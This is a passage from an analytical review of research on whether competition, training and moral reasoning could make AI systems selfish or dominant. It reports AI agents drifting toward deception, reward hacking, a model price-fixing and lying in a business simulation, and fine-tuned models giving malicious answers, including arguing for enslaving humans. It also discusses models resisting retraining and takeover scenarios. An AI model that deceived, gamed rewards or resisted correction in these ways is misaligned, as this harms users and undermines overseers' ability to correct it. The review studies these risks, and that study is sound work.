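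Pilgrim and colleagues write that the behaviour of the cheap, useless agents resembles selfishness as Hendrycks describes it. The comparison is partly right, because the agents that lasted longest were taking money for wrong answers. But they took nothing from each other, and any answer earned money under the rules. Their behaviour looks much more like adaptation to a badly designed payment scheme, and a customer who checked the sums could have stopped it. The experiment does support another of Hendrycks's claims, that competition can spread a harmful trait nobody intended, even when no system is trying to get ahead.

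The experiment used only one model on one kind of task, and the experimenters adjusted the population size and the mutation instruction in a pilot run. Real customers would usually care about both price and accuracy, and Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a follow-up with a market where both matter.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) comes closer to testing selfishness, because deception helped its agents at the expense of rivals or clients. The agents competed for contracts, and could reflect on the results and rewrite their own instructions. Over 50 scenarios, they drifted towards deception, even where an honest approach could have succeeded, and increasingly made excuses for it. However, Pilgrim and colleagues point out that each agent was changing itself, without selection acting on a population. Honest agents didn't have to die out for deception to spread, so a system that can learn from its own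 successes may become deceptive much sooner than evolution could make it so.

### Generosity between agents

Competition can also reward cooperation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play the Donor Game, starting with ten units each. In each round, one member of a pair decided how much to give, and the other received twice that amount. The agents took turns giving and never met the same partner twice, but donors could see how the recipient had recently behaved towards others.

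Each agent has an incentive to keep everything. Suppose every agent starts with ten units, gives five once and receives ten once. They all finish with 15. An agent that gives nothing but still receives ten finishes with 20. If every agent gives nothing, they all stay at ten.

A record of past behaviour can make generosity worthwhile. In theory, a rule of helping only those with a good record can resist simple free riders if

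q × b > c

where c is the cost of helping, b is the benefit to the recipient and q is the chance that the donor knows the recipient's record. This resembles Hamilton's rule, with knowledge in place of kinship. Since a gift in this game is worth twice what it costs, donors would need to know the record more than half the time. The rule has a weakness, because some agents may give to everyone, including the mean ones. They do as well as the careful donors while everybody behaves, but if they become common, free riders can return.

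Vallinder and Hughes ran societies of AI agents for ten generations. In each generation, the richer half of the agents survived after 12 rounds, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became cooperative and developed increasingly elaborate ways of punishing free riders. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents made little progress, and GPT-4o agents grew less trusting. Claude agents did even better when they could pay to punish others, but the other two models failed to make use of this option. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

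All three models faced the same selection rule, so selection alone can't explain why they ended up so different. A population's response to competition seems to depend a good deal on what its members learned beforehand. Pilgrim and colleagues add that this design can't separate selection from a bias in how the new agents write their strategies. For example, Claude might write more cooperative strategies each time it reads the old ones, whichever agents survive. Unlike the agents in the arithmetic market, these agents knew the rules, including that only the best half would continue, and could plan around them.

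*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier study that also found a leaning towards cooperation. In that study, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do badly if both cheat. The researchers then simulated populations in which the more successful strategies spread. Cooperative strategies came to dominate under most of the conditions tested.

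These results are evidence against the claim that competition always makes AI systems selfish towards each other. They are much weaker evidence about how AI systems would treat people, because neither game includes people. Vallinder and Hughes say that we wouldn't want AI agents to cooperate against humans. Agents that were very good at rewarding members of their own group could form a powerful cartel.

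### Agents that can starve

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put language models in a harsher world. Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved around a grid where they could gather food, trade, rest or attack each other. They got no advice on strategy. Each agent used up some food every turn and died if it ran out.

Agents traded most when survival was moderately hard. They made 11 and 12 trades in two games where each turn used up two units of food, 29 where it used up five, and eight where it used up seven. The number of attacks fell from 76 and 85 in the two easiest games to 19 in the hardest. This partly reflects a shorter game, since the hardest one ended after 20 turns instead of 60 because nearly all the agents had died. As a share of all actions, attacks fell only from about 12% in one of the easy games to 9% in the hardest.

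In another version, food was easy to get, but agents needed a partner to reproduce, and the partner could refuse. No agent attacked another in 40 turns. Pasichnyk suggests that agents had no reason to attack potential mates. That may be right, but the evidence is a single game on a smaller grid, in which agents could also message each other. Most other settings also had only one run, so the peak in trade at a cost of five could be chance.

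The simulation is weak evidence about evolution, because each game started afresh and no agent learned from the survivors of an earlier one. It does show that a language model with no history of selection for aggression will attack others in a game where food is limited. Pasichnyk attributes this to the human strategies in the model's training data, which he compares to a genetic memory. He also cites a 2025 study by Xie and colleagues in which GPT-4o and Gemini attacked at rates above 80% when resources were scarce. If these models are imitating how people describe a fight for survival, their selfishness in the game came from training, and selection would only have to preserve it.

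### When helping people pays

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which humans and AI are two populations that affect each other's growth. A single running AI, called an instance, can spend a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans or put everything into making more copies. The paper calls the first behaviour aligned, by which it means using some resources to help humans rather than following a developer's intentions. Instances in one lineage share software and pass on a tendency to help a certain fraction of the time.

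Helping humanity in general gives a lineage no advantage. If people become healthier and richer and build more data centres, every AI lineage benefits, including those that never helped. Selection favours helping only if people direct their support to the instances that helped them. In normal times, a reward can do this. If people choose correctly with probability s, and the reward is a fraction B of an instance's usual output, selection favours helping all the time whenever

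(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

Suppose helping uses 10% of an instance's resources and people choose the right instances to reward 90% of the time. The reward then has to be at least 12.5% of the instance's usual output. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule, with accurate targeting taking the place of relatedness.

Even without rewards, helping people can protect an AI lineage from dying out. A software fault or power failure may hit every instance of the lineage at once. If the AI can't restore itself and people restore only the instances that helped, a lineage that never helps will disappear at the first failure. But a lineage that always helps grows too slowly between failures. Selection therefore favours helping a fraction p/c of the time, where p is the chance of a failure in each generation and c is the fraction by which helping reduces growth. If p is 2% and c is 10%, selection favours helping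 20% of the time.

This insurance is easy to lose. With the same figures, helping disappears entirely if people choose correctly less than about 86% of the time. It also disappears, however accurately people choose, once the AI's own capacity to restore itself reaches about a fifth of what humans provide. A growing AI population can have the same effect without any new technology, because the same human repair effort must cover more instances. People may also leave the work of checking AI behaviour to others, since everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped.

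In the model, humans can die out even if AI gives them some help. In one set of simulations, AI could partly restore itself and humans could at first do little to help it. If the human population grew quickly enough, it could give AI more support, which favoured more helpful AI and led to further human growth. If AI grew too quickly, the process ran in reverse and humans died out. The outcome depended on the timing of random failures, and it favoured humans within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 simulated histories. An AI that depended entirely on humans for repairs could not eliminate them, because its own numbers collapsed as theirs did.

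Selfish AI instances harm people in this model because Lo and Zhao assume they do. They also assume that helping people reduces an AI's spread unless people repay it. Today, companies mostly spread AI by selling help, so for many services, helping may increase an AI's spread. The model fits better where a service benefits everyone and nobody in particular pays for it, as in public health, one of Lo and Zhao's examples.

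The model seems less realistic about people, because in it the willingness to check AI behaviour is an inherited trait that spreads or dies out over human generations. People can change their minds or pass a law within a few years, though even that may be too slow, since there could be between 25 and 120 generations of AI in each human one.

Lo and Zhao also consider direct human control over which AI systems can spread. Penalties have to outweigh what systems gain from selfishness. But if evaluation is unreliable, overly strong penalties can favour systems that only look helpful or find ways around the controls. If people later lift the restrictions without continuing to reward helpful systems, the helpfulness gradually disappears.

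## How training shapes the goals a model ends up with

Competition can spread a tendency such as the aggression in Pasichnyk's game, but today's language models get such tendencies mainly from training. Developers usually train a model to predict human writing, then to answer as a particular character, and then to succeed at tasks. Each stage could leave the model with different goals.

### Learning to predict people

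A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which turn a piece of text into a probability for every possible next token. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the model predicts the next token of a real document and receives a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the actual next token. The penalty is about 2.3 if p is 10% and about 0.7 if p is 50%. Gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Developers repeat this over an enormous amount of text.

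Predicting what people write requires learning a good deal about what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story completed by a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only been pre-trained. In the story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. He puts his own ambitions first and writes her a lukewarm reference.

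Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compare such a model to an author who can invent many characters, which they call personas. A model that can write a jealous David can also write a generous one, so pre-training doesn't obviously make either competitiveness or kindness the model's own goal.

The characters a model can draw on include fictional AIs such as the Terminator and HAL 9000. When Anthropic's researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, ending with the words "my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any of Claude's later training encouraged this goal, and think the model took it from stories about dangerous AI. The example doesn't show that Claude has a secret goal, because the researchers had already written that it had one. But Marks and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Tice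 and colleagues, in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs made it behave better.

### Choosing a character

After pre-training, a model just continues the text it receives, so it may answer a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, making the answers they prefer more likely. Marks and colleagues think this training mostly selects and refines a character that the model could already play.

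Developers generally want a model to have a kind character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains that the company trains Claude to respond to users with warmth and empathy. But *LLMs roleplay characters* criticises the other major companies for specifying only behaviour, such as being cheerful, being truthful and never embarrassing the company, and leaving the model to work out what kind of person acts that way. Several kinds of person could fit the same behaviour. A shop assistant who is cheerful with every customer may like people or may be afraid of losing the job, and the difference would show only when the job was no longer at risk.

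This stage could also give the model a wish to please. People rate its answers, and they often prefer to hear that they are right. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that training has given recent models something like a basic impulse to flatter, which they follow even when it reinforces the delusions of a user at risk of psychosis. A model that wanted to help would stop flattering such a user. Alternatively, the model may have learned flattery as part of the customer-service character that *LLMs roleplay characters* describes. Either way, a wish to please is very different from a wish to dominate, though a system that cared enough about approval might manipulate people to get it.

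### Training for results

In the last stage, developers give the model tasks such as maths problems and coding, and use reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever led to a high score. This can teach the model to check its work and keep trying when something fails. It can also teach the model to care about the score itself, or at least to behave as if it did.

Suppose a model is asked to write a program that sorts lists of numbers, and is scored on three test lists. It could write a program that recognises those three lists and prints the right answers. The model would get full marks even though its program can't sort any other list. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Heylighen compares it to a school that teaches to the test.

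Reinforcement learning on tasks strengthens any method that works, whether or not a person would use it, so human example probably matters least at this stage. If an AI ends up with goals that no human has, this training seems the most likely source. It could also encourage ruthlessness in tasks that reward beating other people. In one simulation, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit, and the model fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Marks and colleagues leave open whether such goal-directed behaviour comes from the character that a model is playing or from something outside that character. A model could have learned price-fixing from text about businesspeople, from training that rewarded results, or from both.

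### Why a model may not learn the goal its developers reward

A model can learn a goal that differs from its training target even when the developers reward exactly what they want. Suppose a hospital trains a delivery robot in a mock-up building, where a green line on the floor always leads to the pharmacy. The robot earns a point each time it reaches the pharmacy. It might learn the goal of reaching the pharmacy or the goal of reaching the end of the green line. Both goals earn the same score in the mock-up, so the reward doesn't favour either one. The robot will probably learn whichever is easier, and a bright green line is easier to recognise than a pharmacy.

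The hospital then moves the robot to a building where the green line leads to the canteen. A robot that learned to reach the pharmacy will look for it, perhaps slowly, but one that learned to follow the line will deliver the medicines to the canteen. A more intelligent version of the line-following robot would reach the canteen sooner. Animals make similar mistakes. If Anyone Builds It mentions studies in which beavers plugged holes when they heard running water but ignored visible leaks that engineers had silenced.

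For a language model, the pharmacy might correspond to "help the user" and the line to "make the user say that I helped". *If Anyone Builds It* claims that the training data fits both goals equally well. In practice the data may favour pleasing people. Suppose raters give one point for each answer they like, and in ten of 100 cases they dislike the helpful answer. A model that tries to help will earn 90 points, while one that tries to please will earn 100. With better raters the two models would score the same, so the developers would still not know which one they had.

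### The comparison with human evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares's best-known example of this problem is our species. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, but people use contraception. Yudkowsky's older essay *Thou Art Godshatter* explains why evolution didn't simply give animals the goal of reproducing. An animal's brain can't work out that a child who eats fatty food now will survive the winter, but it can enjoy the food. In the same way, animals came to find it rewarding to scare off competitors and help their siblings.

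Natural selection gave humans both love and rivalry without "targeting" either. If training works similarly, people could train an AI to be helpful and get one that cares about things that accompanied helpfulness during training. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) summarizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book as arguing that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind is little help in predicting what it will want in different conditions. For example, nobody could easily have predicted that evolution would lead to ice cream or the peacock's tail.

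The title of Hanson's review hints that this argument may also imply things that are false. Children, for example, grow up in one set of conditions and live in another, yet many keep much of what their parents taught them.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks a person's upbringing is a much better comparison for AI training than evolution is. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he argues that we can learn nothing from evolution about whether an AI's values will survive a change of surroundings. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that its safety training doesn't keep up with.) Evolution shaped human brains only indirectly, by slowly adjusting the genes that set them up. Each brain then learned from its own pleasures, pains and surprises. Pope calculates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in 20 years, the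 time evolution takes to make one. Almost everything a brain has learned is lost when the person dies.

On this account, prehistoric and modern humans are different "training runs". The brain of a modern person who uses contraception did all its learning in the modern world. Unlike the hospital robot, that person did not learn what to want in one environment and then move to another. Pope argues that to repeat what happened in evolution, a developer would have to build a second learning system inside the first, give it no goals connected with human values, let it do billions of times more learning, and never supervise it. He compares this to a car company that fits landmines instead of hubcaps, whose explosions would teach other carmakers nothing.

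Pope draws a much simpler lesson from ice cream, which people learn to like by eating it and enjoying it. His advice to developers in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". One reader replied that this assumes developers are aiming for good behaviour. Even those who are may reward bad actions without recognising them, as the raters did when they encouraged flattery.

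Whether the contraception example fails depends on what we think evolution trained. If it trained brains, Pope is right that each generation starts afresh. But evolution also shaped the inborn system that makes sugar and sex rewarding, which developed in one environment and now operates in another. The hospital robot is closer to this second case, and so is a language model, whose weights mostly stay fixed after release. Pope's argument weakens the evidence from human history, but it doesn't show that an AI's goals will carry over to new situations.

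Others question how different gradient descent is from natural selection. *Optimisation selective versus predictive* suggests that they are the same "with a squint", since both search a vast range of possible designs in small steps, with little or no foresight. But it also cites evidence that an evolutionary method of training a language model behaves differently from gradient descent.

Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dog breeding may fit training better than a comparison with evolution in the wild. A company that notices its model flattering people can retrain it within weeks, whereas nobody was supervising human evolution to correct it when people invented contraception. Small, visible mistakes are therefore much less worrying than the evolution analogy implies. Retraining helps less when nobody can see the mistake, or when the mistake gives the AI the power to prevent retraining.

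### Bad code and a wish to rule

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of training on a narrow task could make a model seem broadly malicious. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained the finished model further, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model even argued for enslaving humans.

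At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect, misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, by training models on bad advice about health, law, money, car maintenance and several other subjects. When they asked a model trained on incorrect car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Advice with subtle errors did slightly more damage than advice that was obviously wrong. Their scores don't directly measure a wish for power. An answer that merely expressed a desire for more power didn't count as misaligned unless it also showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

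Vetter and colleagues repeated the experiment on four smaller models whose weights are public. They trained each on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice in one subject, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Another AI graded the answers. These are the shares of answers that were coherent but misaligned:

| Model | Medical advice | Legal advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
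| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21% | 21% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 17% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 25% | 27% |

Models that received good advice on the same subjects gave at most one misaligned answer in 240. The bad advice caused the change, but the rates depend heavily on the test. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge criticism that the questions are few and unrealistic and that the results change with the scoring thresholds. The questions also test only what a model says.

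### The villain in the training data

The persona selection model offers an explanation. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, and a character who slips security flaws into people's code is probably not a nice one. Suppose a model starts out 99% confident that the Assistant is honest, and gives a 1% chance that it is malicious. A malicious character puts a flaw in half of its programs and an honest one in 1% of them. After one flawed program, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to

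(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

After two, it is about 96%. A language model needn't do this sum for training to have a similar effect.

This explanation correctly predicts that the effect disappears when the user asks for insecure code. An honest programmer would supply it on request, perhaps for a security lesson, so the flaws are no longer evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on such requests do not become broadly misaligned. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

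Wang and colleagues also found traces of these characters inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many patterns, or features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Out of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked out ten that influenced misalignment especially strongly. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made misaligned models behave better. After they rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

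Vetter and colleagues amplified a feature linked to "evil" assistants in Gemma 3 and got misaligned answers 62% of the time, without any training on bad advice. Most of the features that caused misaligned answers in the four models involved the pursuit of power and control. Amplifying one of them made Gemma 2 output "One world, one people, all worshipping me". This is some of the most direct evidence that a language model can produce text expressing a love of dominance without ever having competed for anything. But it doesn't show that misaligned models naturally tend toward the theme of power, because the researchers chose which features to test partly by looking for descriptions that mentioned manipulation and harm. Only about a fifth of the features they chose caused misaligned answers.

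They then searched a million web documents for the texts that activated these features most strongly, and found many about villains, domination and abuse, including descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites. Training models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned. In the strongest case, 4.6% of answers were misaligned and about a third were incoherent. Another AI then wrote questions and answers inspired by these documents. After training on them, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% after training on questions and answers inspired by random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned about villains in pre-training, and that the new examples led it to associate the Assistant with one of them. They can't yet tell whether the question-and-answer format or the other AI's phrasing made the difference.

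*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow training wears away a model's existing safety training. Wang and colleagues' results suggest this is not the full explanation. They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, though it had much less safety training to lose. But the two explanations are compatible. Vetter and colleagues found that training on bad advice strengthened features for manipulation and also weakened those for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant.

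Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment that a model had picked up from learning to write insecure code. This suggests that the insecure-code training had changed which character the model was playing without giving it a firmly held goal. If so, further training might remove a good character just as easily.

### Obedience or values of its own

Developers also have to decide what a model should do when it disagrees with them. They could train it to follow any instruction, or give it values of its own and let it refuse orders that conflict with those values.

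An obedient model would have few goals beyond those of its users, and its developers could correct a mistake by telling it to change. But it would help a tyrant as readily as anyone else. A careless order could also make it dangerous, as when Apollo Research told a chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs.

A model with good values could refuse the tyrant. But Marks and colleagues point out that if Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, we can predict that it will also prefer not to be retrained to answer them. That preference would be welcome if a thief had stolen the model. But if the model's values were slightly wrong, it would have the same reason to resist developers trying to correct them.

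Training a model to obey could also shape its character in ways nobody intended. A person who carries out every order may be a loyal employee or may not care who gets hurt. In experiments where users asked for insecure code, obeying didn't make the models malicious. That is mildly reassuring, but a decent person might write flawed code for a lesson and still refuse to hurt somebody, so the experiments don't show how obeying harmful orders would affect a model.

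Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character the company hopes to produce. Marks and colleagues see it partly as an attempt to create a new kind of AI character, since fiction offers few good ones. They would like training data to include traits that are rare in human characters, such as comfort with being turned off or modified. A model that had good values and still accepted correction would avoid the worst dangers of relying on either alone. It is less clear how stable this combination would be. People who care deeply about something rarely let others change their minds for them, so the model would have few human examples to learn from.

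### How human an AI's goals might be

When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Claude has no such ancestors, but it learned language from people who do. Heylighen is probably right that models learn human values from human text without acquiring human drives. But a model may also imitate those drives, and imitated ambition could do real damage if the model acted on it.

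Marks and colleagues expect dangerous AI behaviour to have familiar causes, such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment. They think a model might even come to play the Assistant as a character who resents its mistreatment and sabotages its developer in revenge. Yudkowsky and Soares reject stories about AIs taking revenge for unpaid work and expect something much stranger. In a parable in "Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a superintelligence kills everyone and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets are vaguely human in shape, and their dances, which nobody is there to watch, satisfy drives that the AI picked up in training.

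For today's chatbots, the evidence favours the account given by Marks and colleagues. The features that controlled misalignment in these experiments matched recognisable characters, and changing what an example implied about the Assistant changed what the model learned from it. But they are unsure how complete their account is. They say the model may be like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulation and has no aims of its own, or it may be an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. More reinforcement learning on tasks could make human characters a poorer guide, because it rewards results even when no person would have got them that way.

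An AI is therefore likely to resemble people most in its concepts, manners and character traits, good or bad. It is much less likely to share goals that depend on having a body or a family, such as food, sex and the care of one's own children. Without these goals, even the traits it shares with people may work differently. For example, hunger, tiredness and love can distract a person from a craving for praise, but an AI with the same craving might have no such distractions.

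## Whether a more intelligent agent would rank humans as humans rank animals

Language models learn from text full of people's attitudes to animals. Most people think a human matters more than a pig, and they often give our greater intelligence as the reason. Many people who fear superintelligence expect it to see us as we see animals, and their argument usually starts from how completely humans control what happens to other species.

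### The second species argument

The AI researcher Richard Ngo named this argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost any intellectual task.) Intelligence lets humans run complex societies and use advanced technology, so we control the world more than any other species. If AI systems become better than us at both, humanity could end up as only the second most powerful "species" on earth. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) gives the example of tigers, which are stronger than people but which people control by being smarter. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, because the future of gorillas now depends on what people decide to do.

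AI Impacts quotes a talk in which Bostrom considers whether people could simply turn off a dangerous AI. He asks why chimpanzees never flicked the off switch on humanity, even though they had reasons to. He answers that humans foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this than we are.

One objection to the claim that intelligence brings control is that elephants are far more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any obvious sense. A large difference in intelligence therefore need not lead to control, though elephants and moths have little to compete over. Another objection is that a calculator is better at sums than anybody alive and controls nothing, so the argument has to specify which abilities matter, presumably planning, persuasion and invention. A third is that humans may owe their power less to individual cleverness than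 to culture, which lets each generation use what earlier ones discovered. This may well be right about our past, but it isn't very reassuring, because language models learn from an enormous amount of what people have written down.

Even if the argument is right about power, it doesn't follow that an AI would use its power against us. Parents can do almost anything to a newborn baby, and most look after it. Ngo's version includes the condition that the AI systems don't want to obey us. The conclusion to his *AGI safety from first principles* makes this a separate premise, that AI goals will by default differ from what we want, because human desires are complicated and developers' tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Carlsmith's *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024) reduces the argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second and more powerful advanced species, and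 the conclusion "That's scary". He calls this "very far from airtight logic" and says in a footnote that, with more time, he might add that we couldn't stop superintelligent AIs whose goals conflicted with human interests.

Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 blog post, also quoted by AI Impacts, that two species will come into conflict if both want to be the dominant one, and that the best outcome would probably be for humans and AI to merge. This argument assumes that an AI would want to be dominant, which still needs to be shown. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), doubts that merging would help much. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but now the human adds nothing.

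### What the AI would have to value

An AI that learned from how people treat animals would not necessarily rank humans below itself. People raise billions of animals for food, and the AI might conclude that this is how the strong treat the weak. But a farmer's conduct fits at least three rules: humans come first, one's own kind comes first, or the most intelligent come first. All three give the same result when a human deals with a pig, just as reaching the pharmacy and following the green line earned the hospital robot the same score. The results differ when an AI deals with a human. An AI that had learned to put humans first would be speciesist in our favour, so copying us would make an AI a threat only if it had learned one of the other rules.

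Humans also treat animals inconsistently. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) points out that people treat farmed animals far worse than companion animals with very similar abilities, and use techniques of moral disengagement to avoid noticing the conflict. An AI that imitated us closely might therefore treat people as we treat dogs, pigs or the gorillas in a national park. Some of these outcomes would be much better for us than others, but people would not run their own lives in any of them.

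Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests a reason why a conscious superintelligence might behave better than we do. He calls it "recurprocity", a mixture of recursion and reciprocity. The AI would expect to have a more capable successor, and would treat humans well in the hope that its successor would treat it well. Van Belle gives this principle a high confidence rating, but says his ratings are subjective and he has no empirical evidence for any of his principles. The hope seems reasonable if each AI learns how to behave by studying what earlier ones did. Otherwise, an AI's kindness to us gives its successor no reason to be kind to it. Humans could likewise treat animals well in the hope that AI will treat humans well, but this reasoning hasn't led many of them to give up meat.

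Another possible premise is that the AI would be indifferent to us and would want the resources we use. Carlsmith describes the film *Grizzly Man*, about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among bears in Alaska until one of them killed and ate him and his girlfriend. The director, Werner Herzog, saw in Treadwell's footage of the bears only "the overwhelming indifference of nature" and a half-bored interest in food. An indifferent AI could take our land or electricity without any opinion about the rank of humans, just as a bear can eat a person without one. Carlsmith expects that AI, unlike the bears, would understand us extremely well. That understanding would make it better company and also better at getting what it wanted from us.

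The remaining possibility is capacity ranking, in which the AI accepts that more intelligent beings matter more and applies this to humans. This is a moral view, unlike indifference, and the AI could hold it without copying human habits. Many people already hold this view about animals.

### If intelligence decides who counts

People who excuse their treatment of animals by pointing to their own greater intelligence would have no ready answer if a superintelligence excused its treatment of humans the same way. They could call its conclusion horrible, but they would already have accepted the principle behind it. The AI could even claim to be more principled than they are, since it would be applying their rule to a case they hadn't considered.

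*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) cites the philosopher Shelly Kagan's view that beings with greater cognitive or emotional capacities may have higher moral value. It explains that, if Kagan is right, AI systems with superhuman moral status could have a legitimate claim to scarce resources that takes priority over ours, even at humanity's expense.

How bad this would be for us depends on how steeply moral weight rises with capacity. If a mouse's interests had a weight of 1, a human's 100 and a superintelligence's 10,000, a harm to the AI would count as much as an equal harm to each of 100 people. But it would still be wrong for the AI to kill somebody for a gain to itself worth less than a hundredth of what that person would lose. Eight billion people would together count as much as 80 million such AIs, though AIs that can copy themselves might reach that number fairly quickly.

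An AI that ranked us this way might treat us better than we treat pigs. If a pig's interests had even a tenth of the weight of a human's, it would be hard to justify confining the pig for months so that someone could have a slightly tastier meal. People who defend factory farms by appealing to intelligence therefore have to claim that a less intelligent being's interests have almost no weight, rather than just less weight, and this is the version of the principle we should least want an AI to learn.

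People also leave it unclear whether they mean that animals count for less because they fall below a certain level of intelligence or because they are less intelligent than we are. A superintelligence that set the threshold at roughly the human level would have no reason to put us below it. If it instead gave less weight to anyone less intelligent than itself, we would count for less. But that principle is hard to defend morally, because it makes a person's value depend on who is doing the ranking. The weights in the example avoid this difficulty and still put the AI above us, so clarifying the principle doesn't fully solve the problem.

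The ranking also depends on which capacities count. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), distinguishes "superhuman" AI from "divergent" AI. A superhuman AI is like us in every morally relevant way and vastly exceeds us in at least one. A divergent AI is not humanlike, subhuman or superhuman. It might, for instance, plan brilliantly and feel nothing. If emotional capacity counts as well as intelligence, such an AI might rank below a mouse. Van Belle thinks a superintelligence could envy our ability to fall in love, have our hearts broken and enjoy a meal.

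Even if people could justifiably object to an AI ranking them low, their objection might not change how it behaved, just as good arguments against factory farming haven't closed most of the farms. But developers have some influence over which principles a model learns. If they train it to excuse what people do to animals on the basis that animals are less intelligent, they may be teaching it a principle that also applies to humans.

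### Sentience, personhood and relationships

One alternative is to base moral status on sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) makes the same assumption as Singer, that similar interests deserve equal consideration. On this view, a superintelligence's skill at mathematics would not justify hurting us, because being bad at mathematics doesn't make a burn hurt less. But people would then have to apply the same rule to pigs, and most are unwilling to.

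Equal consideration wouldn't guarantee equal outcomes, either. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* also mentions AI systems with superhuman welfare needs. If an AI's pains and pleasures were a thousand times as intense as ours, its interests could outweigh ours in a conflict even if it counted equal pains equally. So Singer's impartial superintelligence might sometimes decide against us.

Another answer is that moral status stops rising above a certain threshold. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that sentience isn't enough to make animals our moral peers, and that in AI systems we should look first for the features that might make them *persons*. It emphasises what the philosopher John Rawls called the two "moral powers": the ability to form and revise a view of what makes a life good, and the ability to understand and act on fair terms of cooperation. Schwitzgebel asks whether humans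 have already crossed the final threshold, beyond which everyone belongs to a "community of peers", however superhuman some of them may be. If so, an AI that was as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice would still owe us the respect one person owes another.

A threshold for moral status lets people rank themselves above pigs without ranking AI above themselves. An AI might suspect that we had set the threshold just below our own abilities because it suited us, and propose a higher one that only it could meet. Defenders can reply that the threshold is meant to identify who can cooperate fairly, which requires understanding an agreement and keeping to it. On this view, someone who can do this doesn't become unfit to cooperate because a more intelligent partner arrives.

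Babies are a harder case, because they don't yet have the moral powers. Some philosophers say that babies count as persons because they will develop these powers, and others because they belong to a species that normally has them. The second answer also protects people who will never develop the powers, such as those with very severe brain damage, but it makes species membership matter again.

Moral duties could also depend on relationships. Van Belle mentions theories on which people have duties to particular animals because of their relationship with them. A dog's owner, for example, owes it food and walks that nobody owes a wolf. Humans will have made any superintelligence and supplied much of what it first learned, so it might have special duties to us. Van Belle doubts that creating it would earn us any privilege, because he thinks care for parents evolved in human societies where old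 people passed on useful knowledge. A relationship also may not be enough to protect us, since farmers have bred and fed their animals for thousands of years without concluding that this forbids slaughter. And if an AI had closer relationships with other AI systems than with humans, this could count against us.

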